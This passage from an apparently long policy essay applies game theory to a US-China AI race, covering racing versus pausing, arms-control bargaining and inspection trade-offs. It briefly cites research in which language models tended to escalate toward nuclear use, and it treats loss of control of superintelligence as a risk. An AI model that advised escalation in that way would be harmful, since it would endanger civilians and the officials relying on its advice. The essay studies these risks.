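| 0 | 50% | below 1.6 | 1.6 to 8.9 | never | above 8.9 |
| 0.1 | 73% | below 2.8 | 2.8 to 4.3 | never | above 4.3 |
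| 0.2 | 88% | below 1.4 | never | 1.4 to 3.6 | above 3.6 |
| 0.3 | 95% | never | never | below 3.9 | above 3.9 |

Near parity, a state that pauses alone greatly reduces its chance of winning and becomes only a little safer. If both states race at parity, each has a 43% chance of winning safely. If one pauses while its rival races, its chance of winning is only 18%, and the risk of catastrophe falls only from 15% to 12%, because the reckless rival will probably win. At a gap of 0.3, a leader that pauses alone has an 82% chance of winning safely, compared with 81% if it races, and the risk of catastrophe falls below 3%. The follower still races if C is below 3.9, because racing against a paused leader raises its chance of winning from 5% to 18%.

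Catching up therefore has mixed effects. Suppose C is 2. At a gap of 0.2, the leader pauses and the follower races. When the gap narrows to 0.1, pausing becomes too risky for the leader, and both race. At parity, a joint pause becomes possible, provided each state trusts the other, because the follower now has an even chance of winning without cutting corners and so has less to gain from cutting them.

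This is nearly the opposite of the usual pattern, in which the follower asks for limits and the leader refuses. It differs because, in Roussel and colleagues' model, two states that both pause keep their relative positions, so at a gap of 0.3 the leader still has a 95% chance of winning in the end. A leader would like such a pause for the same reason it might like a freeze that preserves its lead. The model doesn't show that the leader would accept a ceiling that let the follower catch up.

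Joint restraint is easier when there is less to win or when nobody is sure of winning. Reducing the winner's advantage from 1 to 0.7 lowers the two thresholds at parity from 1.6 and 8.9 to 0.8 and 5.9. Doubling the uncertainty lowers them to 0.8 and 2.2.

Whether the leader has reason to agree then depends on how high governments think C is. Roussel and colleagues argue that the perceived cost is rising. They cite a 2023 open letter, signed by more than 30,000 people, that called for a six-month pause, a poll in which 61% of Americans saw AI as a risk to humanity, and a declaration on catastrophic risks that 28 countries signed at Bletchley Park in Britain. These are signs of concern, but we can't infer from them whether Washington or Beijing would put C at 0.5 or at 5, and the model's results are very different for those two values.

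### Whether the race is a trust dilemma

In arguing that states face a trust dilemma, Katzke and Futerman give each state a value of 10 if both hold back, 2 if it alone builds superintelligence, 1 if both race to build it and 0 if only its rival does. If a state thinks its rival will hold back with probability p, holding back is worth 10p and building is worth 2p + (1 − p), so holding back is better when p is above 1/9. Katzke and Futerman therefore think inspections could be enough even if they were far from perfect.

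The bar is that low only if the leader values joint restraint far above building alone. Besides a preventive attack and loss of control, Katzke and Futerman point to a danger inside the winning country. Superintelligence strong enough to defeat foreign armies would also let the few people who controlled it overpower their own country's institutions, so an American victory might destroy the liberal democracy it was supposed to protect.

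Even so, they describe a case in which a state that fears superintelligence would build it. The United States is close to superintelligence and sees a 10% chance of losing control if it goes ahead. If it holds back, it sees a 20% chance that China will build superintelligence instead, which it considers as bad as losing control itself, whether or not China keeps control. Going ahead is then the safer choice. To change that, an agreement would have to bring the chance that China builds superintelligence below 10%.

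In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) start from the payoffs that supporters of racing have in mind and change them one at a time until they reach a trust dilemma. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that is at least as good as the most competent humans at every kind of mental work. Only the ranking of the payoffs matters.

| Assumption added | Both hold back | Race alone | Both race | Hold back alone |
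|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point: the case for racing | 3 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Racing makes catastrophe likelier | 3 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Winning may not bring dominance | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Cooperation has benefits of its own | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 |

Making a joint race more dangerous does not change anyone's best choice. In the second row, racing alone still beats joint restraint, and joining a race still beats being left behind, so the game is still a prisoner's dilemma. The choice changes only when racing alone becomes less attractive. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum give several reasons why it might. A state may have to be many steps ahead of a rival, not just one, to dominate it, and the rival can steal its models or sabotage its data centers before then.

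The last row is harder to accept. Cooperation is worth 5 if states can achieve it, but Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum leave open how likely states are to reach the necessary agreements. Without cooperation, racing alone and joint restraint are tied at 3.

Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, compare what a state gains by racing with the shared harm from reckless development. If racing against a cautious rival raises a state's chance of winning from 50% to 80%, and winning is worth 10 more than losing, then racing gains the state 0.3 × 10 = 3. The states are in a prisoner's dilemma if the shared harm is below 3, but joint restraint becomes stable if it is above 3, although a joint race remains possible. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, likewise finds that adding cumulative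 catastrophic risks to a model of the race could create conditions for cooperation.

Abraham and colleagues assume that the two states are equals and agree about the risk, but a leader and a follower may well disagree. If only the leader thinks that the cost is above 3, the follower will race whatever the leader does, and the leader will do better by racing too.

### When holding back does not remove the danger

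Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum decline to say what a state should do if it is certain that its rival will race. Tan (2025) argues in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* that such a state should race too, however bad the possible catastrophe.

In Tan's model, V is the value of a safe AGI, π the chance that it is safe, D the damage from a catastrophe, I the investment and S the loser's share of the benefits. The state that deploys first expects a payoff of (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I. The state that waits expects SπV − (1 − π)D. The catastrophe term is the same in both, so it does not affect which payoff is larger.

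Suppose V is 10, π is 0.8, I is 2 and the loser gets nothing. If D is 100, going first is worth 8 − 20 − 2 = −14 and waiting is worth −20. Going first is better by 6, and the difference would be the same if D were 1,000. Tan points out that nuclear deterrence works differently. A state that refrains from a nuclear first strike avoids the war, so the worse the war would be, the stronger its reason to wait.

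Fear of catastrophe can even speed up the race. If the leader thinks its own system is 90% likely to be safe and its rival's only 80%, it will also expect going first to lower the chance of catastrophe by 10 percentage points. With D at 100, that adds 10 to the value of going first. The leader therefore has more reason to hurry the more it worries about catastrophe and the more confidence it has in its own engineers.

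Tan's result is a good argument against holding back alone, but a much weaker one against an agreement. The catastrophe term cancels because Tan assumes that if one state waits, the other deploys something equally dangerous. That assumption would no longer hold under an agreement that holds both back. Tan makes a similar distinction, noting that Abraham and colleagues study states deciding whether to start a race, whereas the cancellation applies once a race is under way.

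One of Tan's remedies is for the winner to share the gains. If the loser were sure of half, neither side would gain by going first. The leader expects to win, so it would be the one making the concession.

Tan also predicts that a smaller disaster would not stop the race, because the winner would still take everything. That follows if a disaster only makes each government more afraid. But a scare can also lead rivals to negotiate, as the Cuban Missile Crisis did, and a higher D makes an agreement that binds both sides more valuable.

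### From superintelligence to military AI

These models all concern AGI or superintelligence. They rely on a catastrophe that would harm both sides and be at least as bad as defeat. Most military AI poses no such danger.

A faulty drone swarm might kill the soldiers who launched it, or civilians nearby, but the country that built it would survive, and its rival might not suffer at all. Suppose that winning a race in drones is worth 1.2, losing is worth 0.8, and an accident leaves the leader with 0.9. With the same 80% chance of winning, racing without an accident is worth 0.8 × 1.2 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 1.12. The leader would prefer a deal worth 1 only if the chance of an accident exceeded about 55%. Even then, it could remove the danger without a treaty by testing its drones more thoroughly, which doesn't require anyone else's consent.

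Targeting software is similar. Its mistakes mostly harm the people it wrongly identifies, and a government that wants fewer mistakes can improve the software or have people check its output. Katzke and Futerman do not extend their argument this far. They think arms control covering AI in general is unlikely to succeed, and suggest separate agreements for systems such as military drones and automated cyberweapons.

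It is also uncertain whether advanced AI would bring a decisive victory. The political scientist James Fearon doubts it in an essay for *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025). To disarm a nuclear power, an attacker would have to get a great many things right without a realistic test, and the defender could respond with decoys or by smuggling bombs into the attacker's cities. If Fearon is right, winning is worth less and losing is less terrible than the models assume, which should make restraint easier. But this would also weaken Katzke and Futerman's case for a trust dilemma, since they expect rivals to attack a superintelligence project because it would bring a decisive advantage.

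AI in nuclear command is the military use that comes closest to a shared danger. If a system mistook a false alarm for an attack and its government launched, the exchange could devastate both countries, whichever had the better AI. Letting a machine decide to launch would save minutes at most, so the leader has little to gain from being ahead. A state can choose on its own not to let a machine make that decision, but it would still be exposed to its rival's mistakes, so it has a reason to want a rule that covers both.

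Other nuclear uses of AI are harder to limit because they offer the leader an advantage. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn that AI could make it much easier to find nuclear submarines and missiles, which the leader might welcome. But a follower that feared losing its weapons in a surprise attack might prepare to launch at the first sign of one, and a false alarm would then endanger the leader too. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also cite 2024 research in which language models showed a worrying tendency to escalate toward nuclear use, but they allow that AI advice could instead make decisions more reliable. The models in that research are several generations old.

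Automated forces that respond to each other pose another kind of shared danger. In the same collection, the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage compares the stock market's flash crash of 2010 to a "flash war", in which automated systems escalate before people understand what is happening. Neither state could rule this out by testing its own systems, because the danger comes from how the two sides' systems interact. Both therefore have a reason to coordinate, even if the state with the better defenses would give up more.

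Sarah Kreps and colleagues disagree about whether slower development would help. Brundage thinks that fierce competition leads developers to neglect safety. Kreps argues that the greater danger is a long period in which neither side knows what the other can do, and that faster, more open development could be safer. On Kreps's view, the leader should want an agreement to share information more than one to slow down.

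General-purpose models also create a danger from third parties. Fearon expects advanced AI to make it easier for terrorists to obtain biological and chemical weapons, and thinks the United States and China could have a common interest in limiting the spread of such capabilities. The leader would want the follower to accept limits too, since a dangerous model from the follower would be just as useful to terrorists as one from the leader. But Fearon expects such limits to be extremely difficult to agree on, because the same models have so many valuable civilian uses.

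## How the ability to catch up becomes bargaining power

When a race endangers even the winner, the leader has its own reason to agree. Most drones and targeting software pose no such danger, so the follower needs something else to bargain with, and its ability to catch up may be enough. In *Bargaining over the Bomb* (2019), the political scientist William Spaniel argues that a state can win concessions because it is able to build a weapon, even if it never does. Spaniel got the idea in 2009 from a speech in which Barack Obama urged Iran to give up its nuclear program in return for concessions. He set out to show that such offers must fail, but found from his model that they could work.

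The two models differ because the leader in Roussel and colleagues' model can only race or pause, while the leader in Spaniel's can also pay the follower for restraint.

The evidence comes from nuclear weapons. Duck of Minerva's *Explaining Butter for Bombs Agreements* (2012) notes that President Kennedy foresaw as many as 25 nuclear powers by the 1970s, but only nine states have the bomb. According to Spaniel's opening chapter, *Do Nuclear Agreements Work?*, more than five times as many states could have built one. Deals explain only part of that restraint, and few of them resemble a bargain between Washington and Beijing. Three of Spaniel's cases, South Korea, Australia and Japan, are American allies that the United States could reward with protection, which it can't offer China.

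### Three cases

Spaniel's central model, in *The Theory of Butter-for-Bombs Agreements*, has two states that bargain over something both want, period after period. The follower can pay to arm, after which it can demand a larger share. What it can get for not arming depends on which of three situations it is in:

- **The leader would act to stop it.** Preventive action is force, sabotage or sanctions that a state uses now to keep a rival from becoming stronger later. If the follower believes that the leader would rather fight than face an armed rival, it doesn't arm, and the leader pays it nothing for holding back.
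- **Arming costs too much.** The follower would not arm anyway, so again the leader pays nothing.
- **Arming is worth the cost, and the leader would not fight to prevent it.** The follower's threat to arm is now credible, and the leader may pay to avoid it.

"Nothing" here means no more than the follower's present strength already gets it. The model also assumes that the leader can see the follower arming. This assumption matters a good deal for software.

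### What the leader has to pay

Suppose the prize is worth 1 in every period. Both states have a discount factor of 0.9, so a benefit next period counts for nine-tenths of the same benefit now. Receiving the whole prize forever is then worth 10. Fighting now is worth 2 in total to the follower and 5 to the leader, and destroys the remaining 3. If the follower arms, it pays 1 once and gets half the prize, or 0.5 a period, from the next period on.

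Without a deal, the leader takes the whole prize until the follower catches up. It gets 1 now and half of everything afterward, which is worth 1 + 0.9 × 5 = 5.5. The follower gets nothing now, spends 1 on arming and then gets its half, which is worth 0.9 × 5 − 1 = 3.5. It accepts getting nothing at first because fighting would bring it only 2. The leader doesn't fight either, since fighting would bring it only 5. In the appendix to *A Dynamic Theory of Nuclear Proliferation and Preventive War*, Bas and Coe prove a similar result for their own model, in which the leader offers a follower less than the follower could get by fighting while it is arming.

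Now suppose the leader offers a share x in every period in which the follower stays unarmed. Holding back forever is worth 10x. The follower could instead take x once, arm anyway and collect its half from the next period, which is worth x + 3.5. It holds back only if

10x ≥ x + 3.5,

so x has to be at least 3.5/9, or about 0.39. The leader then gets 6.1 instead of 5.5, and the follower 3.9 instead of 3.5. Together they gain 1, which is exactly what the follower saves by not arming. That gain is the surplus, meaning what both sides together save by agreeing.

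Both sides have reason to keep the deal even without goodwill. If the leader stops paying, the follower arms and the leader is back at 5.5. If the follower arms, it loses the payments and gains nothing overall.

Each of the other two cases follows from changing one number. If fighting were worth 6 to the leader, it would rather fight than accept 5.5, so the follower would not risk arming. The follower would get 0.2 a period, equivalent to its fighting value of 2. If arming cost 3 instead of 1, it would not be worth doing, and the follower would again get 0.2 a period.

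### Why cheap copying weakens the follower's hand

Being able to arm cheaply makes a follower's threat more credible, but it can also prevent a deal. If arming costs only 0.3, the leader has to offer at least 4.2/9, or about 0.47 a period. That leaves the leader with 5.3, less than the 5.5 it gets without a deal, so it takes what it can now and lets the follower arm.

The follower can take one payment and then arm, so the leader has to give it one payment more than it would get by arming without a deal. The leader's gain is therefore the cost of arming minus one payment. When arming costs 1, the leader gains 1 − 0.39 = 0.61. When arming costs 0.3, the leader gets 0.3 − 0.47, a loss of about 0.17, even though a deal would still save 0.3 overall.

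| Cost of arming | Share the leader must offer | Leader with a deal | Leader without a deal | What happens | Follower's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.47 | 5.3 | 5.5 | Follower arms | 4.2 |
| 0.5 | 0.44 | 5.6 | 5.5 | Deal | 4.4 |
| 1 | 0.39 | 6.1 | 5.5 | Deal | 3.9 |
| 2 | 0.28 | 7.2 | 5.5 | Deal | 2.8 |
| 3 | 0.20 | – | 8.0 | Follower has no reason to arm | 2.0 |

With these numbers, the leader compensates the follower for restraint only if arming costs between 0.45 and 2.7. The follower is better off when arming costs 0.5 than when it costs 0.3, because the higher cost makes a deal possible. In a 2016 talk at Stanford, Spaniel similarly concluded that a rising state sometimes benefits from making its own nuclear option more expensive.

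This makes deals harder to reach over any military AI capability that a rival can easily copy. If a state can steal a model's weights or train its own model on the outputs of a better one, the leader has little reason to compensate it for holding back. The follower's threat to catch up is entirely believable, but carrying it out takes so few resources that restraint saves almost nothing. Targeting software probably has the same problem, except where it depends on battlefield data that the follower lacks.

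General-purpose models may fit Spaniel's theory even less well, because they earn income and giving them up could cost China money instead of saving it. Large drone forces fit better because they are expensive and earn nothing. The United States is the follower in drones, and its $1.1 billion drone program could in principle serve as a bargaining chip with Beijing.

In this model, catching up raises the follower's bargaining power for a while and then destroys it, because the bargain depends on how much the follower still has to spend on arming. A follower that has already built most of what it needs saves little by stopping. Suppose that arming costs 1 at the outset and that the follower spends the money gradually. As the remaining cost falls to 0.5, the price of the follower's restraint rises from 0.39 to 0.44 a period. Once the remaining cost drops below 0.45, the leader is no longer willing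 to pay at all.

### Two ways the bargain fails

If a deal that suits both sides usually exists, we need to explain why a state would arm anyway. Game Theory 101's *Bargaining over Proliferation*, Spaniel's summary for students, treats this as the main question that any account of why nuclear weapons spread must answer. Spaniel offered two main explanations in a 2016 talk.

The first is that the follower expects to lose its ability to arm. The leader pays only because the follower could still arm, so the payments will stop once it no longer can. Political scientists call this a commitment problem, in which a deal that both sides would prefer fails because one of them would later gain by breaking it. In the example where arming costs 1, suppose this period is the follower's last chance to arm. If it holds back, it will get only 0.2 a period from the next period on, which is worth 0.9 × 2 =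 1.8 today. Even if the leader also hands over this period's whole prize, worth 1, the follower gets a total of 2.8. Arming is worth 3.5, so the leader can't credibly promise enough to stop the follower from arming.

In *Arms Treaties and the Changing Credibility of Preventive War*, Spaniel (2019) explains that the Soviet Union built its first bomb before the United States could credibly threaten a preventive attack. The United States was too exhausted after the Second World War to make such a threat convincing, but Moscow expected it to recover. If the Soviet Union had waited, it would have faced a credible threat later and received nothing in return for waiting.

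Libya is a similar case, although Duck of Minerva lists it among the successful deals. Muammar Gaddafi gave up Libya's weapons programs in 2003 and fell in 2011 to a revolt that NATO aircraft supported. The revolt had causes unrelated to disarmament, but a government considering a similar offer would notice that Gaddafi had nothing left to threaten with.

The same fear limits what a leader can ask for in military AI. If a deal required China to dismantle its advanced chip factories, the leader would have no reason to compensate China afterward. A deal that limited the factories' output but left them standing would be easier for China to trust. Export controls that make copying more expensive could make a deal possible, but controls that China expects to shut it out completely give it a reason to build everything it can first.

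The second explanation is that the leader misjudges the follower's ability. Suppose the leader thinks there is a 60% chance that arming would cost the follower 1 and a 40% chance that it would cost 0.5. Offering 0.44 a period would satisfy the follower in either case and leave the leader with 5.6. If the leader offers 0.39 and the cost is 1, the follower accepts and the leader gets 6.1. If the cost is 0.5, the follower takes one payment and then arms, and the leader gets 5.1. On average the lower offer is worth 0.6 × 6.1 + 0.4 × 5.1 = 5.7, so the leader chooses it and accepts a 40% chance that the follower will arm.

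The follower can't easily correct the mistake by telling the truth. A follower with a high cost also has reason to claim a low one, so the leader has reason to discount whatever it hears. Outside experts might not help much either, since they disagree about how far behind Chinese chipmaking is. The leader may also be unsure why the follower wants the weapon. In *A Bargaining Model of Nuclear Weapons Development and Disarmament*, Benson and Wen (2010) study a government that must choose between paying and using force when it doesn't know the other side's motives.

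### Not knowing when the follower will catch up

In Spaniel's example, everyone knows that if a follower starts to arm, it will be armed in the next period. Real programs have setbacks and lucky breaks. Bas and Coe (2012), in *Arms Diffusion and War*, model a follower that has some chance of acquiring a new technology in each period. The leader knows this chance but doesn't know when the follower will succeed.

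The leader in their model is in a stronger position than the leader in Spaniel's because it can threaten to attack before the follower has the technology. The follower therefore has to make the concessions. The most it can offer is the whole prize until it gets the technology, because both sides know it will then demand a new division.

Let p₁ be the leader's chance of winning a war while only it has the technology and p₂ its chance once both have it. Let λ be the follower's chance of success in each period, c the leader's cost of war per period and C the cost to both sides together. With a discount factor of 0.9, the leader attacks if

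p₁ − c + 9λ(p₁ − p₂) > 1 + 9λC.

The term 9λ(p₁ − p₂) is what the leader expects to lose when its monopoly ends. Suppose the leader would win a war 90% of the time with a monopoly and 50% without one, and that war would reduce each side's payoff by 0.1 a period. The left side is then 0.8 + 3.6λ and the right side is 1 + 1.8λ, so the leader attacks only if λ is above about 11%. Below that, the follower can avoid an attack by making concessions.

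A follower with a 5% chance of success in each period is therefore safer from attack than one with a 20% chance. If the odds rise over time, the leader may sensibly wait, since it would rather delay the losses of war until the follower looks close to success. But the follower may succeed before then. Bas and Coe think this helps explain why the United States did not attack the Soviet Union in the late 1940s. American intelligence expected a Soviet bomb most likely by 1953 and saw only a low chance of one in 1951 or 1952, but the Soviets tested theirs in 1949.

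Bas and Coe caution that this is not conclusive, because the United States was also unprepared for such a war and many officials had moral objections to it. In their model, the lack of preparation is weak evidence that Washington thought the war too costly, since a government that believed it had years to spare would not have prepared either.

Because the leader is uncertain how close the follower is to catching up, the follower can't win concessions at just any time. A leader that thinks catching up is far away has no reason to offer them. Once it thinks the follower is close, it has more reason to do so, but also more reason to use force. In a later study of nuclear deals, Bas and Coe find that agreements are most likely early, when a program is rudimentary, or late, when the leader believes the program is about to succeed, but not in between. A late deal has to be more generous, even though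 the leader can back it with a threat of immediate conflict instead of sanctions. If the follower expects the more generous deal, it will refuse the early one and keep building.

This would make China's refusal of an early offer hard to interpret, because China might want either the capability itself or better terms. Delay also hurts the follower, because it has less left to spend as it builds, and the leader in Spaniel's model eventually stops offering concessions.

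The two theories disagree about where the surplus from a deal comes from. In Spaniel's, it is the money the follower saves by not arming. In the version Coe wrote with Bas in *Economic Origins of War and Peace* (Coe 2012), only war destroys anything of value, so if the leader would never go to war over the program, there is no surplus to share and no deal. Their later study extends this to any costly conflict. When a capability is cheap to copy, the follower saves very little by not arming, and avoiding conflict is the only large gain left. Because sanctions and sabotage count as conflict in that study, Washington and Beijing could still gain from a deal even if neither would start a war over AI.

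The United States also knows more about Chinese AI than it knew about Soviet physics. Public tests show within days roughly how good a new Chinese model is, but not how well the Chinese army uses it or what Chinese laboratories have not released. Those may matter more in a negotiation over military AI.

### Paying with trade, territory or restraint

So far the leader's concession has been a share of the prize, which could be trade, territory or political influence. In arms control the leader also limits its own forces, and it can lose far more from one kind of concession than from the other.

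The deals Spaniel describes hold because the leader can withdraw its concessions if the follower arms. Tariff cuts suit such deals because a government can reverse them, whereas the follower would keep any territory it received even if it armed afterward. The territory Beijing most wants is Taiwan, the home of the chipmaker TSMC, so a concession there could change which state is the leader.

Trade in AI chips has a similar flaw. It is the concession China might value most, but it would also make arming cheaper. If the chips cut the cost of arming from 1 to 0.3, the leader would have supplied them in exchange for a deal that was no longer worth keeping. Ordinary market access, or access to less advanced technology, would do less damage.

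The leader can also offer to limit its own forces, and withdraw the limit if the follower arms. Whether this is better for the leader than offering more trade depends on how much the follower gains for each unit the leader loses. Suppose the follower needs benefits worth 0.39 a period, as in the example where arming costs 1. If a limit on certain American systems is worth 0.20 a period to China, the United States must still provide 0.19 in trade. If the United States loses only 0.10 a period from the limit, it gives up 0.29 a period in total and ends up with 7.1, instead of 6.1 with trade alone. If it loses 0.30 from the limit, it gives up 0.49 and ends up with 5.1, which is worse than no deal. These figures leave out any effect the limit might have on who would win a war.

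The limit is most likely to be the smaller concession when the follower wants safety more than gain. An American system for finding missile submarines might frighten China far more than it benefited the United States, particularly if the United States did not intend to strike first. Promising not to use a system in certain ways could be a smaller concession still, if China believed the promise. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) examines how the United States could credibly promise not to trample its adversaries even if AI gave it a decisive strategic advantage. Such a promise looks hard to make credible if adversaries are very confident that the United States would both gain that advantage and want to use it. If they are unsure, which the paper presents as more realistic, restraint could reassure them enough to prevent a war.

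The leader would also lose income if it capped its own data centers, so it would probably rather offer China trade in exchange for restraint.

A leader also gives up less by accepting limits if its advantage will soon disappear. Suppose having a capability to itself is worth 0.1 a period to the leader, and the follower has a 10% chance of copying it in each period. Keeping the capability is then worth about 0.53 in all, but only 0.18 if the chance of copying is 50%. This is probably the best argument that a rival's progress can make a leader accept limits on itself, and it applies even to capabilities so cheap to copy that Spaniel's payments wouldn't make sense.

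The leader still has to prefer neither state having the capability to both having it. Bas and Coe allow the balance of power to differ between these two situations, since nuclear weapons on both sides can make an advantage in conventional forces matter less. If the leader would win 70% of wars when neither side had the technology and 50% when both did, it would have a strong reason to give up a monopoly that was about to end. If the technology favored the leader even when both had it, perhaps because the leader had nine times as many chips to run it on, the leader would do better to keep it and let the follower copy it.

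### A follower that can copy but not overtake

Catching up and overtaking are different threats. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models AI competition with a follower that starts six months behind. The follower advances through its own research and through diffusion, the spread of knowledge from the leader. Diffusion stops if the follower overtakes the leader, because it then has no one ahead to copy.

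A follower that relied entirely on copying could therefore take away the leader's advantage but never gain one of its own. That limits what it can threaten, but it may also make the threat more useful. Return to the example in which arming costs 1:

- If copying would bring the follower only 0.3 of the prize, arming is not worth the cost and the leader can ignore it.
- If copying would bring it an equal share of 0.5, it can charge 0.39 a period for holding back.
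- If the follower could overtake and claim 0.6, the leader would get 1 + 0.9 × 4 = 4.6 by letting it arm. Fighting is worth 5, so the leader would fight, and the follower would not dare to arm.

The copier in this example gets more from the leader than the follower that could win outright does. This result depends on how much fighting is worth to the leader. War with a nuclear-armed China would be worth far less than 5 to the United States, so China might win concessions by threatening to overtake it. Sabotage and tighter sanctions are more believable responses than war, but they might only delay China. Coe and Bas assume in their simulations that a new nuclear power would at best even the odds against the leader. When the shift in power is smaller, their leader waits longer before attacking, and the follower is more likely to succeed.

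Spaniel's follower pays once and is armed forever, but a follower that copies AI models has to keep copying, because each copy falls behind when the leader releases a new model. Suppose the first copy costs 0.3 and keeping up costs another 0.1 in every later period. Arming is now worth x + 3.3 to the follower, so the leader has to offer about 0.37 a period. This leaves the leader with 6.3, compared with 5.5 without a deal. If the follower only had to pay 0.3 once, the leader would have refused to pay for a deal. A deal may therefore be possible for a capability that is cheap to copy once, as long as the leader keeps improving it and the follower has to spend money to keep pace.

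A freeze would remove that expense, because the follower would need to copy only once more. A freeze would also change what the leader needed from the follower. If the follower could only copy, it could catch up with a leader that stopped alone but not overtake it, so the leader would need the follower's agreement only to stay ahead. If the follower could also advance through its own research, a leader that stopped alone might fall into second place, so the follower's promise to stop as well would be worth much more.

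Chinese laboratories do their own research, but the usual measures don't show how much of China's progress depends on American work. A steady three-month lag is what one would expect either from a follower that copied everything after three months or from an independent rival that started three months late and moved at the same speed. To tell these cases apart, American negotiators would have to look at where new methods first appear, which benchmark scores don't show.

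## Verification: proving compliance without giving away secrets

A follower can get something in return for restraint only if the leader can verify it. The leader will therefore want inspections, but inspectors who see enough to catch cheating may also learn how to defeat the state they are inspecting. Coe and Vaynman call this problem the transparency-security trade-off and say it is why arms control is rare.

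### The model, move by move

As in Spaniel's model, two states bargain in every period. One of them, here the follower, could arm in secret, and the other, here the leader, watches for it. Each period has five steps:

1. The leader either takes costly action against the follower (an attack, sabotage, sanctions or an arms buildup of its own), which ends the game, or offers it a share.
2. The follower decides whether to open itself to monitoring, for example by admitting inspectors or allowing flights over its territory.
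3. The follower accepts or rejects the offer. Rejection also leads to conflict.
4. If it accepts, the follower decides whether to try to arm. An attempt costs k and succeeds with probability λ, and success is obvious to everyone at once.
5. If the attempt fails, the leader detects it with probability τ, which is higher if the follower has opened up.

Without an agreement, the follower arms and keeps inspectors out. In their appendix, Coe and Vaynman point out that it refuses inspectors because whatever they learned, besides the fact that it is arming, would help the leader in a conflict. It isn't trying to hide the arming, which the leader expects anyway. A state that refuses inspections may therefore be protecting secrets that have nothing to do with cheating.

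In a closed deal, the leader relies on its own spies and satellites. In an open deal, the follower also cooperates with the monitoring. Either way, the leader rewards restraint with a larger share, and the reward ends if it catches the follower cheating. A closed deal is possible if

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλG − k.

δ is the discount factor, and S is the surplus, the most the leader can offer as a reward and still gain from the deal. The term λ + τ(1 − λ) is the chance that the leader learns of an attempt by the next period, either because it succeeds or because it fails and the leader detects it. The left side is the follower's expected loss from cheating. G is how much better off the follower would be if armed than if punished, so the right side is its expected gain from cheating, minus the cost of trying.

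Suppose δ is 0.95, an attempt costs 0.05, the surplus is 3 and G is 8. If an attempt succeeds with probability 0.1, the right side is 0.95 × 0.1 × 8 − 0.05 = 0.71. The left side is 2.85 × (0.1 + 0.9τ), so τ must be at least about 0.17. If the follower can arm twice as fast, raising the probability of success to 0.2, the right side rises to 1.47 and τ must be at least about 0.39.

| Chance that an attempt succeeds in one period | Chance of detection the deal needs |
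|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.07 |
| 0.1 | 0.17 |
| 0.2 | 0.39 |
| 0.3 | 0.69 |
| 0.4 | Even certain detection is not enough |

These detection rates are high enough for the deal to hold. At 0.17, a follower that kept trying would have a 40% chance of arming before the leader caught it, but it would lose so much if caught that trying is not worth the risk.

### If inspections gave nothing away

Coe and Vaynman prove that if monitoring raised the chance of detection and had no other effect, a deal would always be possible, however great the temptation to cheat. This is surprising, because a decisive weapon that a state could build quickly seems especially hard to limit safely by agreement.

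Their reasoning is that with perfect monitoring, the leader would be no worse off militarily than without a deal. If the follower started to arm, the leader would know at once and respond as it would have anyway, however slowly or weakly. As long as the deal held, both sides would save the cost of arming and of the response. The follower would have no reason to refuse inspections, and the inspections would never need to be quite perfect.

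The result seems to contradict Spaniel's model, in which the leader would not pay for restraint when arming was very cheap, even though it could see everything. The models differ in how much the follower can arm before the leader reacts. Spaniel's follower can take a whole period's payment and be fully armed by the next. Coe and Vaynman assume periods too short for a state to do much arming in any one of them. Without that assumption the result can fail, as the last row of the table shows. With those numbers, even certain detection is not enough once the chance of success in a single period passes about 38%. That could be a problem for breaches that take only moments, such as loading new software onto drones a state already has.

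### When inspectors learn too much

If inspections do reveal other secrets, an open deal has to meet two requirements. The transparency requirement is much the same condition as for a closed deal, but with the higher τ that cooperation brings. The security requirement is

1 + δW − k + δ[λN + (1 − λ)P] ≤ 1/(1 − δ).

W is what the leader would get from a conflict after learning all it can from inspections. N is what the follower would get once armed, and P is what the follower would get without a deal. The right side is the value of holding the whole prize forever. The left side adds what the leader could get by exploiting what its inspectors learned to what the follower could get by expelling them and arming. If the sum is too large, no division of the prize will keep both states in the deal.

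With a discount factor of 0.95, the whole prize is worth 20. Suppose a conflict would leave the leader with 13 and the follower with 4, destroying 3 as before. Suppose also that arming would raise the follower's 4 to 12. If an attempt succeeds with probability 0.1, W can be at most about 15.25.

Now suppose the leader's own intelligence would detect an attempt only 10% of the time, which is too little for a closed deal. Inspectors at a factory gate might raise that to 30% while raising W only from 13 to 13.5, and the deal would work. Inspectors allowed throughout the factory might catch 90% of attempts but raise W to 16. The deal would then fail, because the leader would do better to use what it had learned.

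The appendix extends the model to two states that can both arm and both inspect. The results are similar, but a single surplus now has to reward both states for restraint. If the numbers in the first example apply to both, each has to detect the other's attempts about 44% of the time instead of 17%. If the trade-off is too severe for either state, there is no open deal.

### Iraq, the interwar powers and the missile talks

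To test the theory, Coe and Vaynman chose settings that differ in period, weapons and participants. For each, they used official records, memoirs and histories to find out whether governments thought they could monitor a limit from outside, and what they feared inspectors would learn.

Their first case is Iraq from 1990 to 2003. After the 2003 invasion, investigators found that Iraq had no weapons of mass destruction and had suspended its programs by 1996, although it planned to resume them once sanctions ended. American intelligence agencies couldn't establish this from outside. They had missed much of Iraq's nuclear program before the 1991 Gulf War, and outsiders discovered other hidden work only when Saddam Hussein's son-in-law defected after a family dispute.

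Inspectors therefore needed to search the presidential palaces, where Saddam lived, and the Special Security Office, which both hid the weapons programs and guarded Saddam. The United States was also helping Iraqis who wanted to overthrow the regime. The CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with coup plotters. On captured tapes, Saddam and senior officials discuss whether the inspectors' latest request would endanger the regime. Nearly all the inspections Iraq obstructed involved sites like the palaces and the Special Security Office. American officials took the obstruction as a sign of guilt.

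Coe and Vaynman conclude that without the trade-off, Iraq would have accepted inspections and there would have been no war. The tapes are good evidence of why Iraq resisted. The claim about the war is harder to accept, because a government that was trying to remove Saddam might not have settled for disarmament.

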